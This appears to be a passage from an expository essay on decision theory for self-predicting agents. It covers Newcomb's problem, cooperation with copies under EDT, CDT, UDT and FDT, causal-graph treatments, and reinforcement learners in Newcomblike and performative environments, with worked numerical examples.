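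Another approach is to change what the agent can ask about itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that may consult the oracle, and it can answer at random in borderline cases. These random answers avoid the diagonal argument. If *contrary* queries the oracle about whether *contrary* is more likely to return 5 than 10, the oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. *Contrary* then returns each number half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

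*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies such oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that chooses each move while unsure of its own strategy. It uses a model of itself to predict its later actions, instead of planning them, and picks the best next move given that prediction. The paper suggests that people do this too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following. The professor does much the same when he forecasts next month's writing.

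*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also describes agents that predict their own actions together with what they will observe. What such an agent learns about its own behaviour can be evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents that resemble it, and the paper concludes that it will reason as EDT recommends. But self-prediction alone does not make an agent evidential, because under one definition of the values Self-AIXI assigns to its moves, it would be causal at each step. An evidential agent also still has to give every act a nonzero probability, or conditioning on an act will again mean dividing by zero.

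### An agent that simulates its predictor

An agent can get into trouble by knowing too much about its predictor, as well as by proving things about itself as in the earlier examples. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem reasons about the agent's code, and the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. The agent runs the simulation, learns what is in the opaque box, and takes both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. The predictor can tell from the code, without simulating the agent, that the agent will take both boxes either way, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while one that could not run the simulation might have got $1,000,000.

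The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* compares two exact versions. Both use PA and the stronger standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), which can prove that whatever PA proves about numbers is true. In both, the agent looks first for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first act for which it finds one.

| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
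|---|---|---|---|
| all proofs in PA | proofs in ZFC up to a length limit | only the opaque box | $1,000,000 |
| proofs in ZFC up to a length limit | all proofs in PA | both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent cannot run the predictor's endless search, but it can prove that the predictor will be right. Its proof shows that the agent takes only the opaque box if and only if PA proves that it does. The box is full under the same condition, so taking only the opaque box implies a payoff of $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes only that box.

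In the second version, the predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove its result step by step. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and it takes both. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that taking both yields $1,000, and it again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both in either case, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

The first agent knows that the predictor is reliable but not what it has predicted. The second knows the prediction, but its axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor's reasoning can be trusted. A commenter on the post suggests that the second agent may therefore be right to take both boxes, but finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking only the opaque box would yield nothing, and cannot prove that it would yield $1,000,000.

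A causalist will say that taking both boxes was right, and that the predictor simply rewards agents who can't find out what it has done. But before the predictor makes its prediction, even a causalist would prefer to be the first agent. The second agent ends up $999,000 worse off because of its extra access, and ignoring the simulation's result once the box has been filled would not change that. To avoid the loss, its choice would have to not depend on the simulation, and the predictor would have to be able to tell.

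## Cooperating with a copy when neither can read the shared procedure

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has to work out what the agent will do. A copy of the agent does what the agent does without working anything out. Suppose an engineer copies a program and runs the two copies in separate rooms, where neither can read its own code. Each copy must cooperate or defect, just once, and each cares only about its own payoff. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and these are the payoffs to the copy that is choosing:

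| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

The copies can know that they will make the same choice without reading their code. The engineer can compare the two files character by character and tell both copies that the files are identical. If the program uses no randomness and both copies get the same inputs, they will either both cooperate or both defect.

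### How strong the correlation has to be

Let p be the probability that the other player acts as the agent does, whatever the agent chooses. Under EDT the scores are

V(cooperate) = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
V(defect) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p

Cooperating is better if 2p > 3 − 2p, that is, if p is above 0.75. For exact copies p is 1, so cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 1. If p is 0.9 the scores are 1.8 and 1.2, and if p is 0.6 they are 1.2 and 1.8.

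A causalist rejects this calculation because it uses two different probabilities that the other player will cooperate, p if the agent cooperates and 1 − p if it defects. The agent's choice has no effect on the other room, so the probability should be the same in both lines. Call it r:

U(cooperate) = 2r
U(defect) = 3r + (1 − r) = 2r + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever r is. Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, and a causalist treats the two alike because cooperating with a copy is evidence that the copy will cooperate but doesn't cause it to.

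Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that the causal calculation gives weight to impossible outcomes in which one exact copy cooperates and the other defects. They also point out that CDT recommends different actions before and after the copying. Before it, a program that follows CDT and can rewrite itself should make itself cooperate, because it will then get 2 instead of 1. Afterwards, each copy treats the other as independent and sees no reason to change. A causalist can reply that this is consistent, since rewriting the program beforehand causes both copies to cooperate and rewriting one of them afterwards does not. But copies that follow CDT and were not rewritten beforehand will still get 1 each, when they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

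Often no single p applies. Let a be the agent's credence that the other will cooperate if the agent does, and b its credence that the other will cooperate if the agent defects. Cooperating scores 2a and defecting 2b + 1, so EDT favours cooperation only if

a − b > 0.5

With a = p and b = 1 − p, this is the 0.75 threshold again.

The difference between a and b matters more than how often players match. Suppose 100 pairs of strangers play, and each person independently has a 90% chance of defecting. On average, both defect in 81 pairs, both cooperate in 1, and 18 pairs split, so 82% of pairs match. Of the 20 people who cooperate, 2 have a partner who cooperates, as do 18 of the 180 who defect. Both a and b are therefore 0.1, so nobody's choice is evidence about anyone else's.

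A useful record therefore has to contain enough people who made each choice. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* quotes a version of Newcomb's problem that meets this condition. The agent has watched a psychologist predict whether 200 people would accept an extra $1,000. A hundred accepted and a hundred refused, and the psychologist was right about all but one.

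### An agent that has its own code as a string

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). His agent has its own source code S and a record X of all its memories and sensory data, both as strings of symbols. It chooses an output in four steps.

1. For each possible output Y, it asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y. Any program that runs S on X would then receive Y. So would any program that runs a different routine which always gives the same answers as S. Dai calls these results logical consequences. They also extend to routines that agree with S only on some inputs.
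2. It treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. If it isn't sure which program the world is, it considers a list of them.
3. For each Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways these programs might run. Write E for one complete way.
4. It returns the Y with the highest value of Σ P_Y(E) · U(E).

The agent never revises its probabilities in light of X before choosing, which is why people came to call the theory updateless. Dai illustrates this with a coin toss. The agent has $100. If the coin lands heads, someone asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $10,000, but only if a predictor expected it to pay after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying brings the agent nothing, but Dai's agent still pays. If the predictor is perfect, a program that pays after heads has an expected total of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050, while one that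 refuses keeps its $100 either way.

In the copies' dilemma, the world is a program that runs S twice on the same X and looks up the payoffs in the table. If S returns "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 2. If S returns "defect", it gets 1. So the agent cooperates, and it doesn't have to estimate p, because the code of the world already makes p equal to 1. It must know where its own procedure occurs in the world, but not what the procedure will return. (Proving that in advance could lead it astray, as in the five-and-ten problem.)

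If the other player runs different code, the agent needs to estimate the probability that the other code will return the same answer as its own. Dai leaves this estimate to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a part of the agent that forms beliefs about such questions, but how it would work is an open problem. Soares and Fallenstein drew a graph in which a single algorithm determines both players' acts, but wrote that it was not yet clear how to represent such logical relations in general.

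### People have no such strings

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai later listed the problems he had hoped to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. One is how people should reason about correlations between their own choices and other people's. Dai's agent can treat such a correlation as a well-defined mathematical question because it has its code and inputs as strings, but people have neither.

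According to a reply to Dai's original proposal, people can use their preferences but cannot state them in full, because the whole structure is too big. The same is presumably true of the procedure that turns those preferences into choices. A person who meets someone with the same upbringing and opinions cannot compare her procedure with his line by line.

In the discussion of Dai's list, a researcher who works on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning, suggests several possible solutions. People's intuitive notion of what kind of mind counts as their own may give them something like unconscious access to their code. Alternatively, a theory might let an agent be uncertain of its code, or let it learn from experience without needing the code. Dai was doubtful because, in his experience, new problems tend to appear just when a philosophical question looks close to being solved.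 The first suggestion also seems too vague to supply a number. A woman may feel that her sister's mind is very like her own and still not know whether they would choose the same way in this dilemma.

Another problem on the list arises for agents who estimate the correlation correctly. Suppose 90% of a population follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, nobody can tell who is who, and people meet at random to play the dilemma. If the UDT agents cooperate, a is 0.9 and each of them can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If they defect, everybody defects, so b is 0 and each gets 1. They should therefore cooperate. But the CDT agents defect and can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

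One commenter thinks this isn't a serious objection to UDT, since an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe it is like them. Dai worries that a CDT agent in this population has good reason not to become more like a UDT agent, which makes it harder to claim that UDT is an advance. The example also shows that resemblances that are easy to fake can mislead anyone trying to estimate a correlation.

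### Sharing only the part that decides

One answer to Dai's question is that the two players need to share only the part of their minds that makes this decision. Two accountants who add up the same column of figures will get the same total, even if they have little else in common. If two people settle the dilemma by comparing 2 with 1, the same short calculation takes place in both heads and determines both choices, so it would be misleading to say that either person controls the other.

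This answer makes correlated choices much more common, but it requires agents to know what determines their choices. Suppose Nora is about to play against Otto, a fellow student. She needs to know that the calculation decides her choice, rather than tiredness, loyalty or a wish to look clever. If she is still torn between the arguments, more of her personality affects the choice and fewer people share her procedure. The choice blindness experiment suggests that her own explanation of her choice would not establish what decided it.

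She can form an estimate without reading her procedure by considering two cases. In the first, the same calculation decides both choices, so they are certain to match. In the second, Otto's choice is independent of hers. Let m be her credence in the first case, and assume that her choice is not evidence about which case she is in. Then a − b equals m, and under EDT she should cooperate if m is above 0.5. If Otto is equally likely to make either choice in the second case, p is m + (1 − m)/2, which is 0.75 when m is 0.5.

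The estimate depends on how she describes the calculation. Suppose people who "choose the act with the highest expected utility" match each other 60% of the time, because some of them follow EDT and others CDT. People who "compare only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing" match 95% of the time. If both descriptions fit Nora and Otto, the narrower one contains more information, so she should use 0.95 and cooperate. If she is sure only that the broader description fits them, and has credence n that the narrower one does too, she might take a weighted average, treating 60% as the rate for pairs whom the narrower description doesn't fit:

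p = 0.95n + 0.6(1 − n)

This is above 0.75 if n is above about 0.43. But almost everyone who reasons in the narrower way cooperates, so defecting would be a sign that Nora doesn't reason that way. So she can't treat n as fixed while she compares her options. If she makes the description more precise, she will find it harder to tell whether it fits.

### Copies that are not quite exact

Another approach is to start with exact copies and consider how much can change before cooperation stops making sense. Exact copies with the same inputs behave identically. If one hums a tune, the other hums it too. Suppose the engineer paints one room red and the other blue. The copies may soon hum different tunes, but they will probably still make the same choice in the dilemma unless wall colour affects how they think about it.

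Other differences are more likely to matter. Suppose a light comes on in one room to show that the other copy has already chosen. The copy that sees the light may start to think of the other's choice as fixed and beyond its influence, a thought the copy that chose first never had. In Dai's terms, the two copies now run S on different inputs, and S may return "cooperate" for one and "defect" for the other. So the agent must know which differences affect this choice, and not just that it was copied, but it doesn't need to know its whole procedure.

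The copies could measure a and b without reading any code by playing many practice rounds for worthless tokens and trying both acts. Each would count how often the other cooperates when it cooperates itself and when it defects. But the copies need to know the correlation that holds when the payoffs are real, and the correlation in practice rounds may be different. Copies playing for tokens may choose on a whim, and a whim could be more or less sensitive to the colour of the walls than a choice with real stakes.

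Small errors in copying lead to a stranger result. Suppose the original procedure would return the same answer in both rooms, but each copy independently has a 10% chance of a fault that reverses its decision, and a copy cannot tell whether its own fault has occurred. If the agent thinks the procedure is equally likely to return either answer, then

a = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
b = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

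Cooperating scores 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so under EDT the agent should cooperate.

Now suppose the agent is 90% sure that the procedure returns "cooperate". If it defects, there is an even chance that the procedure returned "cooperate" and a fault reversed it. So b rises to 0.5, while a rises only to 0.89. Cooperating now scores 1.78 and defecting 2, so the agent should defect. Defecting scores higher once the agent is more than about 83% sure that the procedure returns "cooperate", because the more it knows about the shared procedure, the less its own act tells it about the other copy. An agent that starts undecided and learns about its procedure from its own leanings could get stuck at about 83%, as Skyrms's deliberator got stuck in Newcomb's problem.

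The difficulty comes from applying EDT to the act. Suppose the agent instead compares what it would get if the *procedure* returned each answer:

procedure returns "cooperate": 0.81 × 2 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.9
procedure returns "defect": 0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.1

These scores don't depend on what the agent expects the procedure to return. The two copies act the same way with probability 0.82, but the procedures they inherited match with probability 1. If "the same procedure" means the original without its faults, the agent should cooperate no matter how well it knows itself. If it means whatever produces this copy's act, including the faults, the agent may have to defect.

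### Putting the decision into the causal graph

Causal graphs can represent the difference between an act and what produces it. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff, but there is no arrow between them, so a causalist takes both boxes.

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, adds a node for the agent's decision situation, meaning its beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to, and calls the result a reflexive decision graph. Eells had already added such a node, but he assumed that a hidden cause influences both the decision situation and the prediction, so his metatickle argument applies and the agent takes both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision situation the common cause of the action and the prediction, so the agent's decision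 to take one box leads it to take one box and also leads the predictor to put the million there. Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, and he presents his new view as a form of CDT because every arrow in the reflexive graph stands for ordinary causation.

Spohn finds the idea easier to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she cannot sincerely intend to do so. Spohn replies that she can firmly decide before midnight to drink and refuse to reconsider. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and her drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

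Spohn would still tell Clara to smoke, because in her case the lesion causes the desire. He thinks that if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would neither have the desire nor smoke.

Spohn doesn't discuss the prisoner's dilemma, but his graphs apply to it. If the program decided before the engineer copied it, that decision would be a cause of both copies' acts, so the program should have decided to cooperate. A decision that one copy makes afterwards is not a cause of what the other does. The verdict depends on when the agent decided. In Newcomb's problem, Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to one box all along and only discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without having thought about it. He admits that this suggestion may be the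 weak part of his account, and it is weaker still for an agent who discovers by deliberating that she was committed to defecting.

The reflexive graph also requires the agent to be certain of its actual decision situation, a condition that Spohn takes from Eells. The agents in this section fail it. One could relax the condition by letting k be the agent's credence that it made its decision before the copying. If it did, both copies follow that decision. If not, let r be the probability that the other cooperates, as before:

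cooperate: 2k + (1 − k) × 2r
defect: k + (1 − k) × (2r + 1)

Cooperating is better if k is above 0.5. The agent could estimate k without examining its code, by looking at what it did in similar situations before it was copied. Counting how often the copies match would not help, because deterministic copies with the same inputs make the same choice whether they decide early or late. "The procedure we both inherited" and "the decision I am making now" may describe the same events, but in Spohn's graphs only the first description gives the agent a causal reason to cooperate.

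### The decision rule as a separate node

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs in which each ordinary variable has a second node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. The paper's version of the copies' dilemma fits an agent that cannot predict itself. The agent can see that the other player has identical source code and knows that the code will compile into the same rule for both, but it can find out what the rule does only by deciding.

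MacDermott and colleagues point out that "changing my rule" can mean two things. It can mean changing the compiled program in the agent's own machine, which leaves the other machine as it was. In the graph for this meaning, the physical graph, the source code is a common cause of two separate rules. It can also mean changing how the source code compiles wherever anyone uses it, which also changes the other player's rule. They call the graph for this second meaning logical-causal. In the earlier test, a − b is 0 in the physical graph, because the other player's probability of cooperating stays the same, and 1 in the logical-causal graph.

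We can use this framework to compare the theories by what they calculate and where an agent could get the numbers. Here do(D) means setting the decision D from outside, which cuts its links to its causes. In this framework, functional decision theory (FDT) sets the rule in the logical-causal graph.

| Theory | Expected utility it uses | Choice against the copy | Possible source of the probabilities |
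|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| D] | cooperate | observing similar agents |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D)] | defect | assigning acts to similar agents at random |
| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(D̃)], physical graph | defect | assigning decision rules at random |
| FDT | E[U \| do(D̃)], logical-causal graph | cooperate | no known method |

An agent that follows updateless CDT takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's forecast physically depends on the agent's rule. The agent still defects against a copy, because the copy's rule doesn't physically depend on its own. So choosing a rule instead of an act is not enough to secure cooperation.

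MacDermott and colleagues object that nobody can say how an agent using FDT would find out, even in principle, what follows from changing a rule everywhere at once. An engineer who edits the source code before copying it, then watches what both copies do, is testing an ordinary physical change with two effects. Even CDT favours an edit that makes both copies cooperate. The test doesn't establish what one copy should suppose about the other once both are running.

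An evidentialist avoids this problem, since EDT recommends cooperation in either graph. Self-confident EDT does as well, because if the agent is certain that the copies will match, conditioning on its actual decision situation cannot make it less certain. Clara's case was different because the facts about her desire screened off her smoking from the lesion. (Conditioning on its exact decision rule as well would bring back the division by zero from the five-and-ten problem.)

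EDT can use observations of similar agents, but deciding which agents are similar again requires choosing a description. Suppose Nora has records of other pairs of students who played the dilemma for real stakes. Among all pairs, 70% of cooperators and 30% of defectors had a partner who cooperated, so cooperating scores 1.4 and defecting 1.6. Among pairs who took the same philosophy course, as she and Otto did, the figures are 80% and 20%, so cooperating scores 1.6 and defecting 1.4.

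She has reason to prefer the narrower group if it is large enough that the difference isn't luck. But she and Otto belong to many other groups, and if she searches enough of them, she will find one that supports whatever she already wanted to do. She could guard against this by choosing a grouping using one set of records and testing it on another. For that she needs a long record of pairs and their choices, but she doesn't need to know why they chose as they did.

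## Learning to choose well without a model of oneself

An agent that faces the same kind of problem many times can learn from records of its own choices instead of other people's. It can repeat whichever choice has worked best without examining how it decides. This works well when the payoffs depend only on what the agent does, but it can fail when they also depend on how likely the agent was to make that choice.

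### Many meetings with Death

Suppose a machine faces Tereza's choice between Damascus and Aleppo every day. Surviving the day is worth 10, meeting Death is worth 0, and travelling does not affect the reward. A machine that meets Death still plays again the next day. Death knows the machine's policy, meaning the probability with which it goes to each city, but not where it will go on a given day. He chooses his own city with the same probabilities.

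If the machine goes to Damascus with probability p, it survives whenever it and Death end up in different cities. The average reward is therefore

10 × [p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p] = 20p(1 − p)

This is 5 if p is 1/2 and 0 if p is 0 or 1, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin.

The machine knows nothing about Death. For each city it stores a number Q, its estimate of what going there pays. After each visit it moves that city's number towards the reward r it received:

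new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × r

The learning rate α is 0.5 here. Each day the machine has a 0.9 probability of going to the city with the higher number and a 0.1 probability of exploring the other. Here is how its first five days might go if it starts with 6 for Damascus and 5 for Aleppo.

| Day | City it favours | Machine goes to | Death goes to | Reward | New Q for Damascus | New Q for Aleppo |
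|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damascus | Damascus | Damascus | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Aleppo | Aleppo | Aleppo | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Damascus | Aleppo | Damascus | 10 | 3 | 6.25 |
| 4 | Aleppo | Aleppo | Aleppo | 0 | 3 | 3.13 |
| 5 | Aleppo | Aleppo | Aleppo | 0 | 3 | 1.56 |

On day 6 the machine favours Damascus again. Aleppo was the safer city on day 3, but only because the machine was unlikely to go there, and once the machine favoured Aleppo, Death did too. Over a year the machine may visit the two cities equally often and still meet Death on 82% of days, compared with 50% if it chose by flipping a coin.

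### Where a value learner can settle

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study such problems in general in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. The usual model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of acts, a rule T for the next state, a rule R for the reward, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. T and R depend on the present state and the act. In a Newcomblike decision process, T and R can also depend on the agent's policy.

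Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, careful driving may do better in this experiment. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they rarely take risks, other drivers may cut them off, making careful driving slower and less safe than it was in the experiment.

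The learners in the paper are value-based: they estimate the value of each act and favour the acts with the highest estimates. The main theorem assumes that the learner becomes ever more likely to take an act with the highest, or nearly the highest, estimate. It also assumes that if the learner's policy converges, its estimates approach the true values of the acts under that policy. Standard learning rules meet this second assumption if the learner keeps trying every act, its learning rates are suitable, and T and R vary continuously with the policy.

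Under these assumptions, the learner can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. In each state the learner keeps visiting, every act the policy sometimes takes must be at least as good as any other act, given that the learner follows that policy. Both of Paul's options failed this test, with the policy as the choice and the act as what the policy happens to produce. If some other act were better, the learner would eventually discover this and abandon the policy.

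A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the opaque box with probability q, and that box contains 10 with the same probability q. The transparent box contains 5. The average reward is

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

so the best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But under every policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. The only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both, for a reward of 5.

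The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, the agent takes act 1 with probability q. Each act yields −100(q − 1/2)², and act 1 yields an extra 1. The best policy has q = 0.505 and yields about 0.5. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on always taking act 1, which yields −24.

A learner that stops exploring can settle on a wider range of policies. Bell and colleagues prove that its final policy need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that the acts it still takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, so a learner that stops taking the second box early enough, through luck in its first trials, could go on taking only one box.

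These results depend on whether the predictor forecasts the agent's act or only knows its policy. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the act with a fixed accuracy, which makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process. With the original payoffs and 99% accuracy, a learner would find that taking one box pays far more on average, and would take one. Its choices would match EDT's recommendation against this predictor and CDT's against one that knew only its policy, though it follows neither theory.

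The same is true of the copies' dilemma, in which two copies learn to defect if they draw their acts independently from the same policy and to cooperate if their acts always match.

### When the learner never settles

Bell and colleagues prove that if T and R vary continuously with the policy, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only such policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that always strongly favours one city or the other can't adopt that policy, so its policy never settles.

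A softmax learner chooses each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the act's estimated value and β is the temperature. Equal estimates give equal probabilities, so this learner can mix evenly. At high temperatures it mixes almost evenly whatever its estimates are, and as the temperature falls it more strongly favours acts with higher estimates.

To test it, Bell and colleagues changed the payoff for meeting Death in Aleppo from 0 to 5. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability q, Aleppo pays 10 − 5q on average and Damascus pays 10q. These are equal when q is 2/3. That policy is the only ratifiable one and also the best, and it pays about 6.7. They set the temperature in round n to n^(−a), so a larger a meant faster cooling. They ran 20,000 trials for each value of a across a range, and 510,000 for each of several closely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55. They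 counted a trial as a success if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. A learner that always went to Aleppo would get only 5. The learner reliably found the right mixture when the temperature fell slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly will, with probability 1, never settle on a policy in a three-act problem they call the Repellor Problem. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is to mix the acts evenly. Near that policy, an act yields more reward the more often the learner already takes it, so a learner that comes close to mixing evenly starts to favour one act and moves away again.

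They suspect the same of a simpler game. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Mixing evenly pays −3 on average. Always playing rock pays 0, because every round is a draw, but it isn't ratifiable, since paper would then win. They saw no sign of convergence in five runs of a softmax learner and five of a learner that explored 1% of the time. The exploring learner switched between moves in increasingly long cycles. They have no proof that either learner must fail to settle.

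The share of rounds in which the learner takes each act may settle even if its policy keeps changing. For learners that come to favour a single act in each round, Bell and colleagues prove that any acts with a lasting share must be equally good *when the learner is certain to take them*. In the original Death in Damascus, each city gives a reward of 0 when the learner is certain to go there. The theorem is therefore consistent with a learner that splits its rounds evenly between the cities and gets the worst possible reward.

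### Giving values to policies

The machine would do better if it recorded the rewards of policies instead of acts. Suppose it follows each of three policies for a hundred days: always Damascus, always Aleppo, and a coin toss. Its average rewards will be 0, 0 and about 5, so it learns to toss the coin without knowing why this works. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier studies found that learners of this kind usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. Bell and colleagues think the approach avoids the problem in principle but may not be practical. With 20 states and two acts in each, there are 1,048,576 policies that involve no randomness.

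*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares whole policies, including ones that randomize. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may contain $10 and the transparent box contains $1. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. The paper also reports optimal play in both versions of Death in Damascus. But the agent started with the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in these problems. It also had to represent the policies it might follow, unlike the machine with two numbers.

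A separate line of research calls such problems performative, because a policy changes the environment it acts in, as a traffic-routing system changes the congestion it responds to. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates, which is very close to being ratifiable. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proves that a learner can always reach a mixture of policies that is stable against small adjustments, even if the environment reacts abruptly. After T rounds, the possible gain from such adjustments is at most proportional to 1/√T. But Mandal describes an environment in which, whatever mixture the learner adopts, some larger change would still look like an improvement.

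A stable policy is not always a good one, as taking both boxes illustrates. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for aiming at stable policies that are not the best available, and looks for a method that finds the best one.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study environments that can simulate the agent and base its rewards on what it would do. They argue that an agent needs self-reflection to do well on average across many such environments, because good performance usually requires attention to whatever the rewards depend on. This leaves open how much an agent can achieve without self-reflection.

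### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality for agents that face an endless series of decisions. In each round t, the agent chooses an available option and states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get. It then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis h is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ. The hypotheses might be all programs that run within some time limit.

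A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions.

1. No overestimation: in the long run, the average of eₜ − rₜ is not above 0.
2. Coverage: for every hypothesis h, either hₜ is greater than eₜ in only finitely many rounds, or testing gives the agent a reason to reject h. A test is a round in which the agent takes the option h recommends. The record of h is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over its tests, and across the rounds in which the agent rejects h, this record must fall without limit.

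If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must test it infinitely often. The agent can ignore a hypothesis that predicts a lower reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a choice that has no consistent answer in standard theory. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew which option it would choose and always picked the better one would have to choose the opposite of what it knew it would choose, just as the program *contrary* does the opposite of *predict*'s output.

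The new standard avoids the contradiction. The hypothesis "choose A and get 0.5" is always right, so its record never falls below 0. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and must estimate at least 0.5 in all other rounds. Since the agent may not overestimate in the long run, its reward must average at least 0.5. B gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose A in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

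### How an agent can meet the standard

The agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the smaller of the reward it promises and its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner's account loses the bid and gains the actual reward. Each account also receives small allowances, which add up to infinity over all rounds, but the total paid to all accounts per round goes to zero.

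Suppose one hypothesis recommends B, promises 1, and has 0.8 in its account, while another recommends A, promises 0.5, and has at least 0.5. The first wins by bidding its whole 0.8 and earns nothing, so its account is empty. The second then wins with a bid of 0.5, earns 0.5, and can do the same in every later round. The first can win again only when its allowances add up to more than 0.5. If its allowance in round t is 1/t and its account is empty after round 1,000, B is next tested at about round 1,650 and then at about round 2,720, and the tests continue indefinitely but become rarer.

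Oesterheld and colleagues explain why an agent should not simply follow whichever hypothesis has earned the most per test. Suppose that in each round the agent chooses a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest if none is above 0.5. If the agent happens to test the better hypothesis mostly on lists of small numbers, and the worse one on lists that include large numbers, the worse one will earn more. Comparing each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that particular list corrects for this. Testing at random would also work, as it does in medical trials, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not want rationality to depend on a source of randomness that the environment cannot predict.

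The auction unavoidably needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If an agent ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that promise.

### What the standard guarantees

If some option is sure to give a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and a fast enough program can identify that option and calculate Lₜ, then the agent's average reward will be at least the average of Lₜ in the long run. The agent therefore cannot keep losing money to a bookmaker whose bets it could decline.

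A similar result covers options whose payoffs are fixed but too hard to predict. Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a known amount or bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. If no program the agent has the resources to run can predict the digits better than chance, the agent learns to bet when the known amount is below 0.5 and to take the known amount when it is above 0.5. Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit.

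The first guarantee also leads the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees every act correctly. It does not cover Bell and colleagues' version, because the predictor there knows only the agent's probabilities, so taking one box is not certain to pay.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes are possible when players meet repeatedly. If a pattern of play in a two-player game gives each player more than it could guarantee itself by always making the same move, then there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, any two such agents whose hypotheses include the simplest ones will each get at least the amount they could guarantee themselves this way.

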